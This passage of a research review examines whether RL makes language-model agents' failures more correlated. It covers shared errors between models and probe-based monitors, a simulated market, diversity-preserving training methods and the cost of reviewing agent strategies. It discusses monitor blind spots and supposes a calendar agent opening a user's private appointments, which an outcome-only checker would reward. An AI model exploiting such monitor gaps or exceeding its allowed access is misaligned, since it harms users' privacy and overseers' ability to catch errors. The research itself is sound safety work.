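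In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm had ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches for the job, so the figure includes correct rejections as well as shared mistakes.

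#### Accuracy and independence

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open models and compared the models' yes-or-no answers with probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a claim is true. They set both methods to accept the same share of claims. The formula for two checks splits the rate of shared errors into the overlap expected by chance and the extra overlap from correlation.

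| Method | Overlap expected by chance | Extra overlap from correlation | Both models accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

The probes did better almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

Pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly. A company may therefore gain more by choosing a more accurate second monitor than by choosing one from a different family. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a study in which nine leading judge models together provided only about two votes' worth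 of independent information.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept the claim that 61 is below 72 and the claim that 61 is above 72, they share an error, because only one of the claims can be true. But if both models accept only the false claim, their answers look the same as agreement on the truth. Consistent errors of this kind were more common in the probes' outputs than in the models' answers, so checking for contradictions found a smaller share of the probes' mistakes.

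#### Forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the formula for repeated attempts, three such forecasts carry as much information as about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro concludes that the models behave like one forecaster with some noise.

That conclusion is too strong. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Because the outcome is the same for every model, the errors would be correlated even if the forecasts weren't. Two forecasters who picked numbers at random between 15 and 85 per cent would have an error correlation of about 0.86 on questions with evenly split outcomes. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of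 a shared mistake.

### Similar traders in a simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied agents whose actions affect one another. They asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations. They removed the part of each response that followed from the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. These remaining parts were correlated between models, and more strongly for more capable ones. Averaging them over any number of models could remove at most about half of their variance, roughly what averaging over two independent traders would remove.

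They then placed one type of model in a simulated market alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely as the model's share of traders grew. When every model trader also received commentary wrongly claiming that the asset's stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the price followed the true value less closely as the model's share grew. With only model traders in the market, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42 per cent of the time with the misleading commentary, compared with 100 per cent with neutral commentary.

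Similar agents therefore steadied the market when their information was good and destabilised it when they all received the same bad information. However, no simulation gave the misleading commentary to a varied group of models, so the results do not show how much such a group would have resisted it.

### Separating RL from other causes

These studies show that using several models doesn't guarantee independent errors, but they don't show that RL made the errors more alike. Students wrote the 1986 programs without any RL, and the programs still failed together ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Language models may also share errors because they learn from overlapping text and answer the same difficult questions. Spiro lists shared data, training on human preferences and similar architecture as possible causes, but could not separate them.

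RL could even make each model more uniform while making different models less alike. Suppose one company's calendar agent comes to ask first every time, and another's always reads the calendars. Neither agent varies between runs any more, but a calendar outage would stop only the second. In ModeBench, frontier models each concentrated on a few solutions, and those solutions differed between models. The similarity between two companies' models is therefore a poor guide to how much either one varies between runs.

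Greater accuracy is another possible cause of shared errors. Goel et al. and Kim et al. both found that more accurate models shared more errors, and RL usually makes models more accurate. An increase in shared errors after RL could therefore be wrongly attributed to narrowing.

The missing experiment would measure failure correlation at successive RL checkpoints with accuracy held equal. Researchers could start with tasks that the agent completes almost every time at each checkpoint, by several strategies in the early ones. They would then introduce the same disruptions at every checkpoint: the calendar will not load, the user doesn't reply, or messages to Dana bounce. After many runs with each combination of task and disruption, they would estimate θ, the share of runs that fail. With *p* as the average of θ, the correlation between two runs' failures is

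variance of θ / (*p*(1 − *p*))

In the example with one disabled strategy, θ is always 25 per cent for the agent with four strategies, so the variance of θ and the correlation are zero. For the agent with one strategy, θ is either 0 or 100 per cent, and the correlation is 1. The checkpoints compared would also need the same *p* under disruption, since otherwise an agent that copes better overall could seem less prone to shared failure. Researchers would have to correct for small samples, because having only a few runs makes θ look more variable than it is.

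They would count strategies in undisturbed runs at the same checkpoints. If the correlation rises as the effective number of strategies falls, and the failures occur mainly when a disruption blocks the favoured strategy, narrowing is the likely cause. If the correlation rises while the mix of strategies stays the same, the agent may be carrying out each strategy more uniformly, as the review of the command-line agents suggests. If neither changes, RL has not made the agent's runs more likely to fail together.

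A separate test would cover models from different developers. Researchers would give two unrelated base models the same RL training, and train second copies of both by SFT to the same accuracy. Comparing CAPA between the two RL-trained models with CAPA between the two SFT-trained models, at matching checkpoints, would show whether RL makes different models' mistakes more alike than SFT does.

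## Whether variety can be kept, and at what price

Several training methods keep more variety in a model during RL, and most of them reduce average success only slightly. It is less clear whether the variety is worth having, because each extra strategy gives reviewers more to check, and an agent that changes strategy when told to might provide many of the same benefits.

### Rewarding runs that differ

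In October 2026, Fu and colleagues introduced TJPO (Trajectory-guided Joint Policy Optimization), which rewards an agent when its runs differ in features the developer chooses, such as the places the agent visits.

Giving every run in a group the same bonus for the group's variety would have no effect. Group-based RL compares each run's reward with the group's average, and a shared bonus raises both by the same amount. With *D* as the group's variety and λ as the weight of the bonus,

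(*r*<sub>i</sub> + λ*D*) − (average reward + λ*D*) = *r*<sub>i</sub> − average reward

The standard deviation doesn't change either, so every run keeps the advantage it had before. TJPO therefore gives each run its own credit, based on its average distance from the other runs in the group. It subtracts the group's average credit, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by λ and adds the result to the run's advantage.

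Suppose eight runs succeed, seven by one route and one by another. The pass/fail reward gives them all an advantage of zero. With λ at 0.3, TJPO raises the unusual run's advantage by about 0.79 and lowers each of the others by about 0.11. Failed runs can receive the credit too. If the unusual run were the only failure, TJPO would raise its advantage from −2.65 to −1.85, so training would still discourage it, but less strongly.

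Fu and colleagues tested several weights on ALFWorld's household tasks, rewarding variety in the places visited.

| Weight λ | Success | Variety of places visited | Steps per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary RL) | 91.6% | 0.086 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 92.1% | 0.094 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 90.5% | 0.132 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 0.136 | 8.1 |

How much success drops depends on which kind of variety is rewarded. Rewarding variety in types of action, at a weight of 0.3, lowered the success rate to 86.8 per cent. Each figure comes from one training run, so differences of a percentage point or two may be chance.

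A higher score also doesn't guarantee the kind of variety that matters. In the spray-bottle task, the ordinary agent took one route in seven of eight runs, while the TJPO agent used three routes. Yet each agent found the bottle in the same place in seven of its eight runs, the ordinary agent on the dresser and the TJPO agent on the toilet. The TJPO agent's extra variety came from whether it checked the countertop first. Blocking an agent's usual source would therefore disrupt seven of eight runs for either agent.

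#### Constraints and disruptions

Fu and colleagues then tested whether variety helps when circumstances change. They used their 15 household tasks with two possible sources for the object, and blocked each source in turn. In one condition, the user told the agent to avoid the blocked places, and a run counted as a success only if the agent obeyed. In the other, the agent learned that the places were unavailable only when it tried to use one. The TJPO agent had a weight of 0.5.

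| Condition | Runs per agent | Ordinary RL | TJPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 120 | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| User forbids one kind of place | 240 | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| One kind of place is unavailable | 240 | 77.9% | 85.4% |

The TJPO agent succeeded 20 more times under the constraint and 18 more times under disruption, but two fewer times on the original tasks. The small loss could easily be due to chance. The gains are larger, but they come from only 15 tasks and one trained agent of each kind.

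Random variation in the agent's first choice can't explain the gain under disruption. As in the disabled-strategy example, it doesn't change the average success rate, and an agent that never switched would fail in about half its runs. Both agents did much better than that, so they must often have switched after a refusal. If unblocked runs succeeded at the normal rate, the ordinary agent recovered in about 57 per cent of blocked runs and the TJPO agent in about 73 per cent. Training for variety seems to have helped by making the agent better at using an alternative when it needed one.

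Fu and colleagues did not report how varied the untrained model's strategies were, so TJPO may have preserved strategies that ordinary RL would have removed, or it may have added variety that the model lacked before training.

### Rehearsing strategies the model has found

TJPO can credit only the strategies that appear in the current group, so it can't help one that has become too rare to appear. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) reports simulations of this problem with two equally rewarded sets of answers. In 832 of 900 simulations, one set became so rare that it was expected to appear less than once per group. That set recovered within the next 200 updates in only 2.6 per cent of those cases.

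Re:Max, d'Aliberti and colleagues' replay method, avoids this by storing a solution whenever the model solves a training problem in a new way. It keeps up to 16 solutions per problem, one for each strategy. At every update, the model also trains on the stored solutions to one problem, all with equal weight.

In an idealised model with *k* stored strategies, this rehearsal changes a strategy's score in proportion to

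1/*k* − (the strategy's current probability)

Suppose the calendar agent has four stored strategies and asks first in 84 per cent of its runs. Rehearsal lowers the score for asking first at a rate proportional to 0.59, and raises the score of a strategy that has almost vanished at a rate proportional to 0.25. Ordinary RL would barely change that strategy's score.

The researchers added rehearsal to two RL methods and tested it on ModeBench's single-answer problems. Re:Max is MaxRL with rehearsal. The table shows how adding rehearsal changed each method's results. "Solved" means at least one of eight attempts was correct.

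| Model | MaxRL: solved | MaxRL: pairwise diversity | Dr. GRPO: solved | Dr. GRPO: pairwise diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +31 points | +0.30 | +34 points | +0.29 |
| Falcon3-1B | +13 points | +0.05 | +44 points | +0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +15 points | +0.09 | +28 points | +0.13 |

Rehearsal improved success as well as variety. Part of the benefit comes simply from storing a successful solution. With the smallest model, storing only the first solution found for each problem produced 58 per cent of the full gain in diversity over Dr. GRPO. Giving Dr. GRPO 50 per cent more attempts during training, without rehearsal, barely changed diversity.

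The variety also had some practical value. The researchers took four correct answers to a problem, then removed an option from the problem, such as a colour or an ingredient. Adding rehearsal to Dr. GRPO raised the chance that at least one answer still worked by 20 percentage points in graph colouring and 10 in PantryPlan, but by only 0.1 in MathIR. To benefit, someone has to generate several answers and check them, which a user who asks to move one meeting won't do.

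#### Rehearsal compared with a KL penalty

A strong KL penalty also preserves variety, but only variety that the starting model had. On PantryPlan, the smallest model trained with a penalty of β = 0.3 had a pairwise diversity of 0.93 and solved 82.5 per cent of problems in eight attempts, compared with 0.56 and 79.7 per cent for Dr. GRPO with rehearsal. However, much of the starting model's variety on PantryPlan was probably guesswork. On MathIR, the same penalty cut the share of problems solved to 20.7 per cent, compared with 81.6 per cent with rehearsal, and diversity was low with both methods. Rehearsal also offered the better trade-off in graph colouring.

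Rehearsal takes little extra computing, adding 2.4 per cent to training time for the smallest model. It also needs a program that can label strategies during training, which is harder to provide. ModeBench includes one, but a developer training an agent would have to write their own, perhaps one that checks the order of actions in the log.

Li and colleagues avoid exact labels by storing the starting model's own solutions. Before training, they draw 128 answers to each mathematics problem, discard the wrong ones and keep the few that differ most in meaning. Their method rehearses a stored answer only when the model has become less likely to produce it than it was before training.

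Selective rehearsal seems to work better than constant rehearsal. In tests on six sets of mathematics problems, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 24.8 per cent accuracy in one attempt. Constant rehearsal of the stored answers reduced that to 21.7 per cent. Selective rehearsal gave 24.9 per cent and slightly increased the share of problems solved in eight attempts, from 45.4 to 46.9 per cent.

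### Dividing the reward by frequency

Inverse probability scaling, proposed by Sinha and colleagues, divides each reward by the share of runs in the group that reached the same outcome. This removes the advantage an outcome gets from being common.

In the earlier group of eight runs on Dana's meeting, four succeeded by asking first, one by proposing a time and one by acting first, and two failed. Suppose the developer counts each successful strategy as a separate outcome. Asking first has a share of one half, so each of its successes gets a reward of 2. The other two strategies each have a share of one eighth, so their successes get 8 each. The failures get 0. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 3.

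| Run | Ordinary advantage | Advantage after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Success by asking first | +0.58 | −0.33 |
| Success by proposing a time | +0.58 | +1.67 |
| Success by acting first | +0.58 | +1.67 |
| Failure | −1.73 | −1.00 |

Training now discourages asking first, even though that strategy worked, until the other strategies catch up. In the idealised model, each outcome's probability ends up proportional to its reward.

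Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of single-answer problems in which several hypotheses fit the same data. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method raised the share of valid hypotheses the model found from 16 to 44 per cent in causal inference, from 32 to 90 per cent in reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10 to 61 per cent in genetic interactions.

These gains depend on estimating frequencies well. On causal inference, groups of four runs found only 17.6 per cent of the valid hypotheses, little more than ordinary GRPO. Larger groups did better, but unevenly, because dividing by a very small share can make training unstable. The researchers set a minimum share to limit the instability.

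Choosing strategies in proportion to their success rates lowers overall performance when the strategies differ in quality. If one strategy succeeds 95 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, the idealised agent would use the first in 66 per cent of runs and the second in 34 per cent. It would succeed in about 79 per cent of runs overall, compared with 95 per cent if it always used the better strategy.

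The method also preserves only the differences that the developer defines as outcomes. In the researchers' grid experiment, the trained agent reached both end points about equally often but used only a few of the paths to each. If the developer defines the outcome for Dana's meeting only as "moved to Tuesday at ten", scaling does not help preserve the different ways of moving it.

### Cheaper ways to get variety

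Raising the sampling temperature requires no training, but it restored little of the variety that models had lost. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried six temperatures, from 0.5 to 2, on small models trained with Dr. GRPO. Pairwise diversity in graph colouring never rose above 0.021, whereas a model trained with rehearsal scored 0.562 at a temperature of 1.

Temperature had a larger effect on GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched off. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased the average number of distinct correct solutions in eight attempts from 0.67 to 1.15, but lowered the accuracy of single attempts from 62.1 to 55.9 per cent. For Kimi K3, raising it from 1 to 1.5 cut accuracy from 97 to 21 per cent because most answers reached the length limit. An agent that gets only one chance to change a calendar can't make up for lower accuracy by trying again.

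Penalising repeated words worked no better. Fu and colleagues tried two such penalties on their household agent, and the variety of places it visited stayed below 0.09.

#### Different plans during training

In *StraTA*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) vary the agent's plan instead of its individual words. Their agent writes a short plan at the start of each task and follows it throughout. They found that raising the temperature still produced very similar plans, so they sample 32 plans for each task and keep four that differ in meaning. The first is the most typical, and each later one is the least similar to those already chosen. The agent then attempts the task eight times with each of the four plans.

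In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, selecting different plans raised the success rate from 79.0 to 87.9 per cent on household tasks, but only from 64.0 to 64.6 per cent in the simulated online shop. The full method took only slightly more time per update than GRPO.

Xue and colleagues report success rates but not how many strategies the trained agent still uses. Trying varied plans during training may only help the agent find the best one, which it then always uses. A monitor could compare the agent's actions with a written plan, but a fixed plan can hinder the agent when conditions change during a task.

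#### Two models instead of one

A company could instead divide the work between two models with different habits. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared eight answers from one frontier model with four from each of two. All 21 pairs found more distinct solutions than their two members did on average, but only by 0.12 to 0.27 solutions per problem. Ten pairs found more than either member did alone. Using two models for an agent avoids retraining, but reviewers then have to learn the faults of both.

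### The cost of reviewing more strategies

Suppose a company wants 95 per cent confidence that a strategy goes wrong in fewer than 5 per cent of runs. Reviewers need to read 59 runs of that strategy and find no faults. If an agent has four strategies, they need to read 59 runs of each, or 236 in total, provided a program can sort the log by strategy. Otherwise they have to read runs at random until they have seen enough of the rarest strategy. That takes about 590 runs if the agent uses it 10 per cent of the time, and 5,900 if it uses it 1 per cent of the time.

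Reviewing a few common strategies therefore takes much less work than reviewing one common strategy and several rare ones. Methods such as Re:Max push strategies towards equal use, which makes each one easier to examine. But they also make the agent use a risky strategy more often. For example, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would act without asking 2,500 times a day instead of 100 if that strategy's share rose from 1 to 25 per cent.

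d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that a different solution may be risky or costly even when it passes the checker. Sinha and colleagues likewise note that preserving diversity can preserve undesirable behaviour if the reward doesn't penalise it enough. For example, the calendar agent might find a free hour by opening Dana's private appointments. If the checker looks only at the final calendar, Re:Max would store that run as a new strategy and keep rehearsing it, because the method never removes a stored solution. TJPO could also give the run extra credit for being unusual.

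A developer can reduce this risk by deciding which strategies are acceptable before rewarding variety. With rehearsal, reviewers could inspect the stored examples and delete the bad ones. That takes work, but less than searching the whole training log, because the store holds only one example of each strategy per problem.

Research on these training methods reports changes in success and variety, but none of it measured whether a person or program monitoring the resulting model caught more or fewer of its errors.

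### Changing strategy on instruction

An agent can have several strategies without choosing among them at random. It could always ask first when the user wants to be consulted, and always act first when the user wants speed. Its runs would then differ between instructions but not between repeated attempts under the same instruction.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to behave in roughly this way when a question is ambiguous. It can guess what the user means, answer several possible meanings, or ask. The prompt states a cost for each clarifying question, α, and for each word of the answer, β. The model's reward is

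accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. If asking a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, the model should ask when the penalty for a question is 2 points, but not when it is 20.

The researchers had the model hold many conversations with a simulated user, under different stated penalties. For each question and pair of penalties, they found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the question's possible meanings. They used the average so that one lucky guess would not make guessing look best. They then fine-tuned the model on the best conversations that used that sequence, and repeated the process three times.

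If the penalty per question is fixed, training tends to favour whichever strategy suits it. Varying the penalty and stating it in the prompt helps preserve variety, because the model then needs several strategies to earn the most reward.

The table compares how often the trained model, Gemma 2 9B, and two stronger models asked for clarification on a set of general-knowledge questions. The stronger models received the costs only in a prompt.

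| Model | Question costs 0 | Question costs 2 | Question costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

The trained model also responded sensibly to costs it had not seen in training, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as questions became more expensive. Both Gemini models date from 2025, and newer models may follow such instructions better without special training.

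Control over individual responses was much weaker. When raising the penalty for asking a question from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was best, the trained model made the right change 45 per cent of the time, and 62 per cent on a second set of questions, about financial documents. When a change in the penalty per word altered whether the model should answer several meanings, it made the right change only 9 per cent of the time on the first set and 14 per cent on the second. Because the model so often failed to adjust correctly, a monitor could not yet treat every departure from the expected strategy as suspicious. The tests also covered only short question-and-answer conversations, not agents that change files or calendars.

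Reliable control of this kind would provide some of the benefits of variety without random variation. A user could forbid a strategy, and a company that knew the calendar service was down could tell every copy of the agent to ask the user instead. Reviewers could check each strategy under the instruction that calls for it. But nobody would know to give a new instruction at the start of an unexpected outage, so all copies might fail together unless the agent noticed the problem and switched strategies by itself. Repeated runs would also agree more often, so a monitor would lose some of the warning it gets when runs disagree.

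A company could restore some variation by having ordinary software choose the instruction. If the software rotated four strategies and recorded each choice, an unexpected fault in one strategy would affect about a quarter of the runs, and the monitor would have a record of which strategy to expect in each. The agent would have to follow the instructions far more reliably than the model Berant and colleagues trained. Berant and colleagues did not measure monitoring either, and none of these studies compares an agent trained to follow instructions with one trained for variety. The two kinds of training may work best together, since the household agent that Fu and colleagues trained for variety was also better at avoiding places its user had forbidden.
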